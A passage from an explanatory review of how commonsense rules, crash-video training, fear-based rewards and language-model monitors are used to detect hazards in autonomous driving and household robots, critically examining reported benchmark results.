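*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of inference into a program, which works in five steps:

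1. Neural networks convert the images from six cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above, classify the traffic light as red or not red for the car, and classify what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing lanes.
2. The developers write rules about how drivers usually behave near lights and obstacles.
3. The program looks for collective behaviour, meaning at least two vehicles that do the same thing close together within 20 seconds, and checks whether it fits the detected objects.
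4. If it does not fit, the program assumes that the behaviour is real and that the detector made a mistake.
5. The program corrects the detector's output, for example by changing the light to red or adding an obstacle.

The rule for obstacles is a default rule with exceptions:

if several vehicles change lanes in the same place, and neither an intersection nor a known obstacle explains it, conclude that something unseen is blocking the lane

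This could help in exactly the situation where a detector is useless, when a lorry hides the obstacle from the camera.

Kimbrell and colleagues tested the system on recordings from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows the results for traffic lights in eight recordings. The "constant answer" column shows the accuracy of a program that always gives the more common answer in each recording. These values can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

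| Recording | Accuracy, detector alone (%) | Accuracy, with rules (%) | Accuracy, constant answer (%) | Red lights caught, detector alone (%) | Red lights caught, with rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 47.9 | 95.5 | 56.0 | 14 | 99 |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76.3 | 83.9 | 76.3 | 41 | 73 |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24.5 | 66.7 | 77.7 | 5 | 66 |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50.7 | 84.2 | 50.2 | 15 | 94 |
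| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 40.8 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 5 | 63 |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 25.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 10 | 84 |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.2 | 40.6 | 67.6 | 8 | 21 |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 12 | 32 |

(The 2026 paper prints 85.5% for the first recording with rules, but its precision and recall imply 95.5%, the figure in an earlier account, Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*.)

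The rules helped in every recording, often by a lot. But the detector was poor, partly because of simulated bad weather. On its own, it did clearly worse than always answering "red" in six of the eight recordings, and even with the rules, the system did worse in three. Always answering "red" would be useless for driving, but the comparison shows how little the detector contributed. The same rules might help a good detector much less.

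In each of Towns 2, 3 and 4, the rules also led to higher accuracy with 200 vehicles than with 100, probably because the program had more collective behaviour to observe. On a quiet residential street, there may be no other drivers to observe when a ball rolls out between parked cars.

In four recordings of a stopped vehicle blocking the road, the detector alone was right in 23% to 93% of frames, and the system with rules was right in 100%. But every frame contained an obstruction, so a program that always reported one would also have scored 100%. The recordings cannot be used to measure how often the rule gives a false alarm when drivers change lanes for some other reason.

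### When to consult the rules

Running the rules on every frame takes computing time and gives them more chances to be wrong. Kimbrell and colleagues therefore tested a version that uses them only when the neural network is uncertain. For unfamiliar objects, the measure is

uncertainty = number of classes / total evidence

where the network learns to produce more evidence for inputs like those in its training data. With four classes, a total of 40 gives an uncertainty of 0.1 and a total of 5 gives 0.8 (invented totals). For traffic lights, the researchers used a simpler measure, which is high when the network gives neither answer a high probability.

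On four new recordings with noisy input, this version raised the accuracy for traffic lights from 61–79% to 83–96%. Most frames in these recordings showed a red light, so always answering "red" would have been more accurate than this version in two of the four. The threshold also depended on the average uncertainty over the whole recording, which a car in traffic would have to estimate beforehand.

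The researchers then put animals on the road that were absent from the network's training data. The detector alone found none of them. The version with rules detected them in 29% of the relevant frames in one recording and 33% in the other, with no false alarms. These shares match two in seven and one in three, so they may come from only a few frames. It is also unclear how much of this small success was due to common sense, since the program used the high uncertainty itself to identify the animals.

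If a system consults its rules only when the network is uncertain, the rules can't correct the network's confident mistakes. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues more broadly that storing more everyday facts does not make a system robust outside its expertise. The system also has to apply the right knowledge at the right time, whereas many AI systems, the paper argues, work like "fact calculators" that draw inferences from whatever facts people give them. An uncertainty threshold is a crude way to decide when to reason, and it does not help the system decide which rules matter in the scene ahead.

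### Explaining why something disappeared

Rules can also help a system keep track of objects that have gone out of sight. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) does this by abduction, the kind of reasoning a driver uses to work out why a pedestrian has raised a hand. For each frame, the system detects objects, predicts where the objects it was already tracking should now be, and measures how well the predictions and detections overlap. A logic program then matches predictions to detections and explains any that are unmatched with an event, such as "enters the view", "hides behind" or "missing detection". It chooses the combination of matches and events with the most overlap and the lowest total penalty, where unlikely events have higher penalties.

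In one video, a car drives behind a bus. At frame 235 the detector finds the bus but not the car. The car's predicted box overlaps the bus, so the program infers that the car is hidden behind it. When a car appears at frame 268, the program identifies it as the same car.

The system can also predict where a hidden object will come out. In another video, a car disappears behind a turning vehicle at frame 179, at horizontal position 631 in the image. The program expects it to reappear at frame 202, at position 738, which corresponds to a movement of about 4.65 pixels per frame:

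631 + 4.65 × 23 ≈ 738

If that position is in front of the camera car and the time is near, a further rule issues a warning.

Suchan and colleagues evaluated the tracking on standard video collections, using older detectors. Tracking accuracy is 1 minus the number of errors per true object. Errors include misses, false detections and identity switches (when the system confuses one object with another).

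| | Accuracy, without → with abduction (%) | False detections | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 45.7 → 50.5 | 785 → 1,311 | 1,097 → 165 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.7 → 32.6 | 1,261 → 1,899 | 539 → 115 |
| MOT 2017 | 41.4 → 46.2 | 4,877 → 5,195 | 779 → 800 |
| MOT 2020 | 49.5 → 50.7 | 5,271 → 4,120 | 36,560 → 17,658 |

For the KITTI cars, the system made 932 fewer identity switches and missed 743 fewer cars, but it also made 526 more false detections. A program that assumes hidden objects still exist will sometimes keep tracking objects that have gone. In traffic, the improvement may well be worth the extra false detections. The gain was smallest on MOT 2020, whose cameras film crowds from slightly above, so people seldom hide each other completely.

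The method was fast enough for ordinary traffic, at about 34 frames per second on KITTI, but with 100 objects a single frame took four seconds. The researchers did not measure how often the warnings about hidden objects were right. The rule can warn only of objects that the camera has already recorded, so it could not warn of a child who had been behind a van all along.

### Rejecting implausible descriptions

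*Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin) proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with, and that a missing explanation is evidence of a fault. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes how a reasonableness monitor checks a sentence like "a mailbox crosses the street". The monitor looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and finds that crossing is a kind of moving. One of the monitor's rules requires anything that moves to be a person, an animal or a vehicle. A mailbox is none of these, so the monitor rejects the sentence. It accepts "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane" because a storm can push objects along.

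The early tests were easy. In *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, Gilpin (2019) reports 100% accuracy on 24 driving plans, which covered every combination of four traffic light states, three movements and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin notes that this is unsurprising with so few combinations. A hundred people also rated how convincing the monitor's explanations were, at 3.94 out of 5, though this doesn't show that the explanations were correct.

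For a harder test, Gilpin corrupted the human annotations of nuScenes, a real driving dataset, by giving objects the wrong label or the wrong size. Monitors that worked separately were right about 85.6% of objects. When another program combined their explanations and gave priority to possible threats, the figure rose to 93.5%, and the share of missed errors fell from 7.3% to 1.7%. Many random errors like these are easy to spot. A car labelled "pedestrian", for example, is far too wide to be one, whereas a real detector is more likely to confuse things of similar shape and size.

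One example from this test shows that a system can detect an error and still respond to it badly. Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and the system correctly reported that the object was too tall for a cone. It then reported that it was ignoring objects detected to the right, where the pedestrian was. Acting on this report would be more dangerous than accepting the wrong label, because a car would at least try to avoid a cone.

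Implausible descriptions can also be true. A mattress may slide across a motorway after falling off a lorry, and a monitor whose only rule about mattresses is that they do not move would reject the report when the driver most needs it. The hurricane exception works because Gilpin wrote it into the program, along with exceptions for earthquakes, tornadoes and floods.

### What hard constraints leave out

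Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every annotation in their dataset satisfied, so they left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians often break. Enforcing that rule would have been dangerous because, if someone ran across the road between two junctions, the program would have had to remove either the "pedestrian" or the "crossing" label to make its output consistent.

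The constraints that remain have little to do with danger. A box labelled "pedestrian, crossing from the left, in the car's lane" satisfies all 243 of them, though it may describe a child about to be hit. Like a detector of impossible events, hard constraints miss most dangers because most dangerous events are possible.

Some of the supposedly impossible combinations occur in reality. One constraint forbids a light from being both red and amber, yet British traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green. The Oxford annotators must have given that phase a single colour, or the rule would have been dropped. Another constraint, as the researchers paraphrase it, is that "a cyclist cannot brake". Every box must also contain one of the ten agents, so the scheme has no valid description of a dog or a rolling ball. These rules describe the conventions of a dataset, and a system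 that enforced them on the road would treat those conventions as facts about the world.

### Defaults and unreliable inputs

The usual response is to replace hard constraints with default rules, which allow exceptions. In Kimbrell's example, a driver stops by default when people are waiting at a crossing but drives on after confirming that they do not want to cross. A default such as "pedestrians usually cross at crossings" could make a car check more carefully for pedestrians near a crossing without ruling them out elsewhere.

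Developers still have to think of the exceptions to each rule. Kimbrell and colleagues made an exception for intersections in their rule about lane changes, but drivers also change lanes together when a lane ends, when an ambulance comes up behind them or when most of them want the same motorway exit. Each exception that the developers forget causes false alarms. There could be no false alarms in the recordings where every frame had an obstruction, so those recordings could not show which exceptions were missing.

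The more serious problem is that a sensible rule can be applied to wrong inputs. When the program and the detector give conflicting answers, Kimbrell and colleagues' system uses the program's answer, assuming that the other vehicles' behaviour has been classified correctly. But that classification depends on the same cameras as the detector. Heavy rain that hides a traffic light may also blur the cars around it, so both sources of evidence can fail together.

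A rule can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct inputs. One rule concludes that the light is red if the vehicle in front has stopped, but that vehicle may have broken down at a green light. That mistake causes a short delay. In another example from the paper, a driver sees a group of vehicles ahead ignore what looks like a stop sign and infers that it probably isn't one. If the sign is real, the driver could enter crossing traffic. Both inferences have the same form, but the second needs much stronger evidence because acting on it removes a precaution.

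Kimbrell and colleagues mention milder responses to a disagreement, such as giving a warning or asking the detector to look again, which would suit a system that cannot determine which of its two sources is wrong. But they also write that their results prove that perception with added common sense can reach 100% accuracy and full autonomy. Simulated recordings cannot establish that, especially since software drives the other vehicles and probably makes them behave more uniformly than people do. Cars have crashed when a built-in assumption failed, which is a reason to test such rules on real roads before trusting them.

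### Who writes the rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues consider the effort of writing 243 constraints by hand negligible compared with annotating the videos. Rules are also easy to inspect and change. Kimbrell points out that experts can update them when the law changes, without retraining the neural network.

However, 243 constraints on 41 labels cover very little of the world. To get more rules with less work, Gilpin wrote a script that searched the Massachusetts driver's manual for sentences containing words such as "if" and "because". It produced 221 rules, of which Gilpin kept 90. Even good rules may apply only locally. For example, Massachusetts allows drivers to turn right at a red light, but according to Gilpin it is forbidden at most intersections in the Boston area.

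A driver's manual also leaves out what its readers already know. It may mention children playing near a road, but not that a child is hard to see behind a van. Lenat's Cyc project faced the same problem, which a longer manual would not solve.

Instead of writing rules, developers can train a model on examples to learn what is plausible. *Learning Visual Commonsense for Robust Scene Graph Generation* (2020) describes a system in which one model labels the objects in a picture and their relations, a second corrects labels that seem implausible, and a third component chooses between the two models' labels. When the first model labelled a giraffe's head as a dog, the second corrected it, since "head of giraffe" makes more sense than "dog of giraffe". In a rarer case, the first model correctly recognised that somebody's legs were not on a bench, but the second placed them there. A model that has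 learned what is usual may also relabel an unusual, dangerous scene as an ordinary one.

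## Learning danger from examples, penalties and language models

Developers can train a model on danger directly instead of writing rules or teaching it what is usual. Some collect videos of real crashes and train a model to learn what comes before them. Others penalise a system for getting close to harm while it learns to act. More recently, developers have used language models to judge danger, since their training text may describe hazards that the project's cameras never recorded.

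### Learning from recorded crashes

Accident anticipation means predicting a crash from dashcam video before it happens. For each frame, a model outputs a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system gives an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) notes that older driver-warning systems often rely on measures such as the time to collision. Time to collision works for a lorry braking ahead, but it gives no warning of a child about to run after a ball, because the child is not yet on a collision course with the car.

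The training videos show when each crash happened but not how dangerous each earlier moment was. According to Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, earlier methods typically label every frame of a crash video 1 and every frame of a safe video 0, then give less weight to frames far from the crash. The loss for a crash video has this form:

loss = −Σ e^(−(T − t)/c) × log p(t)

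Here T is the time of the crash, p(t) is the risk score at time t, and c sets how quickly the weight falls as frames get further from the crash. If c is one second (an invented setting), a frame half a second before the crash has a weight of 0.61, and one three seconds before has a weight of 0.05. A risk score of 0.2 then adds 0.98 to the loss at half a second before the crash, but only 0.08 at three seconds. Unlike a detector's loss, this loss depends on how soon the crash happens.

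Zhao and colleagues object to labelling video from three seconds before a crash as 1, because the car may still be driving normally and the label teaches the model that normal driving is dangerous. Their model instead predicts when a crash will happen. It outputs 20 scores, one for each tenth of a second up to two seconds ahead, and is trained to give a 1 only for the moment of the crash. The system raises an alarm if any score passes the threshold.

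The new target helped a model that processes short clips but not one that processes a single frame at a time. On CAP, a large collection of accident videos, it raised the clip model's main score from 0.370 to 0.429 and lowered the single-frame model's from 0.283 to 0.248. A single frame doesn't show how fast things are moving, which may be why a model needs clips to predict the moment of impact.

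### Earlier warnings and false alarms

Researchers also measure the time between a model's first alarm and the crash. *Predict and Resist* (2025) and *ROAR* (2025) both make a long interval one of their goals. But a model can achieve a long interval by giving alarms all the time, since every alarm in a crash video comes before a crash.

Something like this happened when the dashcam company Nexar compared five systems on 672 videos of crashes or near misses and 672 of normal driving (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025, *BADAS*). Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and random scores would get about 0.50 on this test.

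| System | Average precision | Mean time from alarm to crash (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DSTA | 0.53 | 9.8 |
| UString | 0.48 | 9.1 |
| Rule-based collision warning | 0.58 | 8.7 |
| BADAS-Open | 0.86 | 4.9 |
| BADAS-1.0 | 0.91 | 3.9 |

DSTA and UString gave the earliest warnings but were hardly better than chance. The BADAS models were far more accurate, but they too gave alarms earlier than people would. Ten annotators trained in defensive driving marked when they would have reacted in 726 events, and the median was 1.7 seconds before the collision. The models may sometimes detect a real sign of danger sooner than a person, but some of their early alarms are probably false ones that happened to precede a crash.

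Zhao and colleagues therefore count an alarm only if it comes after the point where annotators marked the first visible sign of trouble. On CAP this limits the average warning time to 1.86 seconds, even for a perfect model. They also report recall only for thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below a limit. The table shows their model's average recall on CAP for clips taken at different times before the crash.

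| Limit on false-alarm rate | 0.5–1.0 s before | 1.0–1.5 s before | 1.5–2.0 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 72% |
| 10% | 67% | 40% | 21% |
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 2% |

Without a limit on false alarms, the model seems able to predict most crashes almost two seconds ahead. With a limit of 1%, it catches a third of them in the last second and almost none before that. Even 1% is a generous limit. The safe clips in this test last half a second, so a 1% rate means 1.2 flagged clips per minute of driving, and a 10% rate means 12. Flagged clips often come in runs, so a driver would hear fewer separate alarms, but the researchers consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable. A warning half a second ahead would also give a person little help, because a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in that time. An automatic brake could at least reduce the speed of the impact.

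Developers can shift this balance by changing the labels. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained versions of BADAS with the last 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds before a collision labeled as dangerous. Going from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds raised recall from 90% to 96% and moved the average alarm 1.5 seconds earlier, but lowered precision from 79% to 74%.

### Which crashes the videos show

A model learns danger from the crashes in its training data, but many of these do not involve the car with the camera. Nexar's researchers found that such crashes made up between 40% and 92% of the accidents in three older datasets. The highest share was in DAD, with 150 of 163. A model trained on these videos learns to give an alarm for a collision two lanes away, which the driver can do nothing about.

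Other datasets contain accidental clues. In CCD, the crash videos are mostly low-quality clips from YouTube, while the normal driving videos are high-quality recordings from another collection. Many methods have an average precision above 99% on CCD. *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) attributes this to the difference in picture quality and leaves the dataset out of its tests.

A high average precision can also come from a test set with a high share of crash videos. Nexar's version of the DoTA dataset has 327 crashes and 40 safe clips, so random scores would get about 0.89. BADAS-1.0 scored 0.95, and UString, which was close to guessing, scored 0.90. The chance that a crash video gets a higher risk score than a safe one does not depend on this share. For BADAS-1.0 on DoTA it was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

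### Adding rare crashes

BADAS starts from V-JEPA 2, the video prediction model, but most of its success comes from training on crash videos. Average precision was 0.71 when V-JEPA 2 was left unchanged and only a simple classifier was trained on its features. Training the whole model on the crash videos raised it to 0.93. Learning to predict ordinary video evidently did not make danger easy to detect from the features, although the model could quickly learn to detect it from examples.

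BADAS-Open, the version trained on 1,500 public videos, caught fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than with cars, and far fewer with animals. The researchers expected this because its training data contained no such cases. A child running into the road is similar to the cases it handled poorly.

*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nexar expanded the training set for BADAS-2.0 from about 40,000 to 178,500 labelled videos. The researchers ran the old model on millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips with high risk scores to human reviewers. Clips that the old model had wrongly scored as very dangerous went into the training set as safe examples. The researchers also searched an index of recordings for rare situations, such as animals crossing or junctions at night.

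On Nexar's main test, the share of safe clips that caused an alarm fell from 10.9% to 4.6%, while average precision rose slightly, from 0.925 to 0.940. The model predicted 79% of crashes with animals before they happened, up from 66%, but this was still the weakest result among ten groups. The model judges two-second clips, and an hour of driving contains 1,800 of them, so a 4.6% rate would still cause about 83 false alarms an hour. Ordinary driving may be easier than the test clips, so the true number could be much lower.

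This way of collecting data can also miss hazards. The old model finds only clips that it already rates as risky, and staff find only the situations they think to search for in the index. Any other hazard will enter the training set only by chance, if at all.

### Subtracting a learned fear

Crash videos teach a model to recognise danger but not how to respond to it. Reinforcement learning can teach the response through trial and error, using a reward that accounts for danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* why the obvious method, a large penalty for every crash, can fail.

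Lipton and colleagues worked with deep Q-networks, which estimate the total reward that will follow each action. The networks train on recent experience, so once the system has learned to avoid crashes, crashes disappear from the training data and the estimates for dangerous states drift. Eventually the system crashes again and has to relearn to avoid crashing. They compare this to a self-driving car that must occasionally hit pedestrians to remember that it should not.

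Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. This fear model has its own permanent store of the states that preceded each past catastrophe, so it doesn't forget them. Training then moves the value of an action towards this target:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that the action leads to, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action from there, F(s′) is the fear model's output between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much fear counts. Suppose that a simulated car can take a bend fast or slowly, and that λ is 10 (all values are invented):

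| | Reward | Best future value | Fear | Target without fear | Target with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 20 | 0.60 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 18 | 0.01 | 18.8 | 18.7 |

Adding the fear term makes the car learn to slow down instead of going fast, even if it gets round this bend safely every time. The fear values are not true probabilities, because half of the fear model's training examples come from the store of dangerous states. Such states are much rarer in practice, so the model will tend to overestimate the danger.

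In a simple game, a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary Q-network learned to stay on the hill but later began walking off the edge again. With intrinsic fear, the player stopped falling within 14 attempts in every run. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, a fear model that reacted only in the last five moves was too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended the range to 20 moves. Nexar's researchers faced a similar choice when they decided how many seconds before a crash to label as dangerous.

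Scores improved in all three Atari games, but in *Seaquest* the player lost lives about as often as before, perhaps because the extra points outweighed the losses. A penalty for danger can thus raise the reward without making the system safer.

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much fear can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best possible strategy is in dangerous states for at most a share ε of the time, the reduction is at most λ × ε. With ε at 1% and λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, that is only 0.005. With λ at 40, as in the hill game, it is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee. The assumption that the best strategy is rarely in a dangerous state is also doubtful for driving. The proof counts a state as dangerous if a catastrophe is only a few steps away, and a car on a two-lane road is always one turn of the wheel from oncoming traffic.

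The main weakness is that the system has to cause catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them. This is acceptable in a game, but not for a household robot learning about boiling water.

### A reward based on human pulse

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) uses a driver's pulse as a signal that can come before any accident. When people are startled or anxious, the body moves blood away from the fingers, and the pulse there weakens. Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. A network then learned to predict pulse strength from what the driver could see. It predicted a weak pulse near walls and in tight turns, even when the car didn't hit anything.

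The prediction became part of the reward for a Q-network learning to drive in the same maze:

reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse strength

With w at 0.25, a fast approach to a wall with a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.2 would get a total of 0.35. A slower approach with values of 0.5 and 0.8 would get 0.73 (these values are also invented). Intermediate weights such as 0.25 worked best in the experiments. With them, the car learned faster and drove for longer before its first collision than with the task reward alone. When only the pulse counted, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

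McDuff and Kapoor also checked whether the network had only learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall. A reward calculated from the exact distance did worse, so the pulse seems to carry more information than distance alone, although they tried only one formula for distance. The evidence that the network could predict a pulse is weaker, because they compared its predictions with random guesses, which are easier to beat than always guessing the average. The driving results they report also come from the participant whose pulse the network predicted least well, though they write that the other participants' models gave similar results.

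A pulse also reflects what frightens people, which is not always what harms them. Someone who has cooked for years may feel no fear on seeing a pot handle over the edge of a stove. Data from four people in one maze can't show how often fear and danger would differ in a kitchen or on a road.

### Later uses of learned risk

Both experiments are old, but newer systems still use a learned estimate of danger to choose actions. One approach sets a limit on expected harm and adjusts the penalty for harm during training until the system stays within that limit. SafeVLA (2025) applies this kind of constrained learning to vision-language-action models.

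Another approach uses other people's crashes, so the system can learn without crashing. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) describes a driving model from November 2026 that proposes six possible paths for the car. The model first ranks the paths using what it learned from imitating human drivers, but the researchers point out that this training matches a driver who crashed as closely as one who braked. They therefore added a safety selector, which adjusts the ranking using each path and the model's collision-risk score. To train it, a program checked which of the six paths would have hit another road user in each of about 9,100 recorded clips. The selector was trained to choose, from the paths that hit nobody, the one closest to the real driver's.

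The collision-risk score comes from imitating BADAS-2.0, and its average precision is within 0.02 of that model's on five tests. On two new sets of dangerous situations, BADAS-3.0 chose a safe path more often than any other published planner tested. The selector needs recordings in which the movements of everyone nearby are known, which are much harder to produce than labels for whether a crash occurred.

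### A fast model and a slow one

Language models offer a way to judge hazards for which nobody has collected examples. In 2023 Amine Elhafsi, Rohan Sinha and colleagues published an early version of this idea, *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. An object detector listed what was in a driving scene, and a language model judged whether anything on the list could make the car behave unsafely. One scene has a lorry carrying traffic lights, which a car should not obey even though a detector would be right to label them as traffic lights.

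A large language model is too slow to judge every frame. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha and colleagues, 2024) adds a fast first step that turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists for ordinary scenes. A slower model runs only if the scene is unlike all of them, and works out what to do. While that model runs, the robot keeps to movements that leave it a safe way out.

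Because this first step looks for anomalies, it could miss a hazard that looks ordinary, such as a pot handle sticking out over the edge of a stove, and the slow model would then never receive the scene.

HD-Guard, which Pu and colleagues built in March 2026, monitors household robots for danger. A fast model with 9 billion parameters, MiniCPM-o 4.5, first labels each frame green, yellow or red. Green means nothing is near the robot, so the system checks only one frame per second. Red stops the robot at once. Yellow covers anything doubtful, such as a robot holding an object or standing near a stove. The system then checks five frames per second and sends recent frames to a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which reasons in writing before it answers "danger" or "safe". While the larger model is working, the fast one continues to monitor and can still stop the robot.

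The table shows how the larger model changes the results on HomeSafe-Bench.

| Share of videos (%) | Fast model alone | HD-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the danger began | 45.0 | 24.9 |
| Warning in time to prevent harm | 20.1 | 26.9 |
| Warning after harm became highly probable | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Warning only after the impact, or none | 29.7 | 32.2 |
| Timing score (out of 100) | 17.8 | 24.9 |

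The larger model removed many premature warnings, but most hazards still got no timely warning. HD-Guard gave some warning in 86.5% of the videos, which implies that in about 19% the only warning came after the impact. With the fast model alone, this happened in about 4%.

HD-Guard took 3.10 seconds on average to answer, about half as long as Qwen3-Omni, and the timing score does not include this delay. In the earlier example of the toddler and the pot, even a warning based on the first frame of danger would arrive at 7.1 seconds, just after the point of no return. Pu and colleagues argue that the system compensates for its delay by reacting 2.39 seconds early on average. But this average does not make up for the delay in videos where the system reacts late, and a system that reacts early because it misjudged the scene is not reliable.

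The researchers' comparison of reasoning ability is unfair because they wrote the knowledge that the video was supposed to test into HD-Guard's instructions. HD-Guard recognised the danger of the sealed container in the microwave, which GPT-5.1 had missed, but its instructions include the rule that a sealed container plus heat means danger, along with rules about water in hot oil and plastic on a stove. HD-Guard is therefore partly a return to hand-written rules, with a language model used to determine when they apply.

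The larger model also receives only the last few frames. In one video, it missed a hazard because the important clue appeared only in earlier frames. Since no video in the test is safe throughout, the results do not show how often HD-Guard would stop a robot that was acting safely.

### Written rules and human feedback

Developers of systems that use written rules can take those rules from existing safety law. For *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 54 rules on traffic, construction and warehouses, mainly from US workplace regulations and a set of road rules. They paired each of 3,006 photographs with five groups of rules. For each pair, a vision-language model must decide whether the scene complies with the rules, violates them or is unrelated to them. In principle, a company could change what counts as a hazard by editing a rule, without collecting new photographs.

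To save labelling work, Ng and colleagues put each question to the model with two prompts. If the answers differed or the model reported low confidence, a person supplied the correct answer. Otherwise, they added the model's answer to the training data. The table compares a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training, after training on human labels only, and after training on the mixture of human and model labels. The last column shows the accuracy of always answering that the rules do not apply, calculated from the full dataset.

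| | Untrained (%) | Human labels only (%) | Mixture (%) | Human labels in the mixture | Constant answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 60.4 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 1,054 of 4,000 | 58.5 |
| Construction | 39.8 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 1,362 of 3,995 | 66.9 |
| Warehouse | 39.0 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 1,246 of 4,000 | 55.6 |

Given the rules but no training, the model did far worse in two of the three areas than always giving the same answer would have. After training, it was right about nine times in ten, with roughly a third of the labelling work or less. Oddly, replacing two thirds of the human labels with the model's own answers improved accuracy in the warehouse area by six points. This may be because each test has only 500 questions about 100 photographs, and differences between training runs may also have played a part. A predictable weakness of the method is that no person checks a mistake the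 model makes confidently under both prompts.

People could also write explanations, for example that a worker handling chemicals has no face mask. The system added these to the prompt for similar photographs if they did not disrupt earlier answers. Training on 1,500 examples with explanations gave 87% to 90% accuracy, about the same as training on 4,000 without explanations.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to hazards in general. The training and test photographs involve the same 54 rules, so nobody knows whether the model could apply a new rule, and that ability is the main attraction of putting rules into words. Ng and colleagues also removed clauses with "except" or "unless" to make the rules easier to judge. In safety law, those clauses cover unusual cases, which are the reason for using a language model.

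Google DeepMind's ASIMOV project addresses exceptions to safety rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues gave models a written list of rules, called a constitution, and had them judge whether a robot's action would be acceptable. They generated the rules automatically from images and hospital injury reports, then had a model look for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and amend the rule to fit. With the best generated constitution, the models' judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with rules written by people or with no rules. The test did not measure how robots acted.

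A second version of ASIMOV, also from 2025, adds video. Pu and colleagues consider it too general for household robots because it covers physical dangers of all kinds rather than the particular mistakes robots make.

### Speed, data and unfamiliar hazards

The systems differ most clearly in speed. The smallest version of BADAS-2.0 takes 2.8 milliseconds per judgement, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 centimetres. BADAS-3.0 takes under 50 milliseconds, in which the car travels less than 70 centimetres. HD-Guard takes 3.10 seconds, in which it travels 43 metres. The model that Ng and colleagues used takes about 2.5 seconds to judge one group of rules and explain its answer, which is fast enough for a daily site inspection but not for a falling load. Intrinsic fear adds no delay, because the fear model is needed only during training.

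| | What developers must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crash videos | tens of thousands of labelled videos | misses kinds of crash that the videos lack |
| Intrinsic fear | a simulator in which the system can fail | has to experience each kind of catastrophe |
| Pulse-based reward | recordings of people in similar scenes | learns what alarms people |
| Language models | written instructions, often some labelled images | slow, and sensitive to the wording |

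On familiar hazards, training on examples has a clear advantage. Nexar's researchers also trained Cosmos, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, on their crash videos. Its average precision on rare types of crash was 0.941, compared with 0.984 for the smallest BADAS-2.0 model, which has 22 million parameters. These rare types still count as familiar, because the researchers had searched for them when collecting the training videos.

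Developers can also combine the two and let the small model make the decision. When BADAS-2.0 detects a risk, a fine-tuned language model can describe the hazard and recommend an action. Its recommendation exactly matched the reference answer for 43.6% of 887 test images, up from 12.2% before fine-tuning. Exact matching is strict, since "brake now" would not count as "slow down". But because the language model runs only after an alarm, it can't catch a hazard that the small model missed. HD-Guard has the same problem, as its larger model never receives frames that the fast model labels green.

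The best evidence on unfamiliar hazards comes from crash videos, and it is discouraging. BADAS-Open had no animals in its training data and missed many of the crashes that involved them. Language models should do better, because their training text describes far more dangers than any company has filmed. HD-Guard and the system by Ng and colleagues do not test this, since the relevant rules were already in the instructions or the training data. A fair test would leave one kind of hazard out of both the training videos and the written rules, then compare how many of those hazards each system catches at the same false alarm rate.

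## Whether the additions make systems more reliable in use

A system that catches more hazards in a test will not necessarily injure fewer people once it is in use. The case for adding common sense to cars and robots rests on four premises:

1. Failures in the field come from missing common sense and not from poor sensing.
2. Developers can write down what is missing, or a model can learn it.
3. The addition does not cause new errors that cost as much as the old ones.
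4. Gains on tests carry over to use.

Driverless cars are the best place to check these premises, because US investigators publish reports on serious crashes and companies file public reports when they recall a vehicle or its software.

### The Tempe crash

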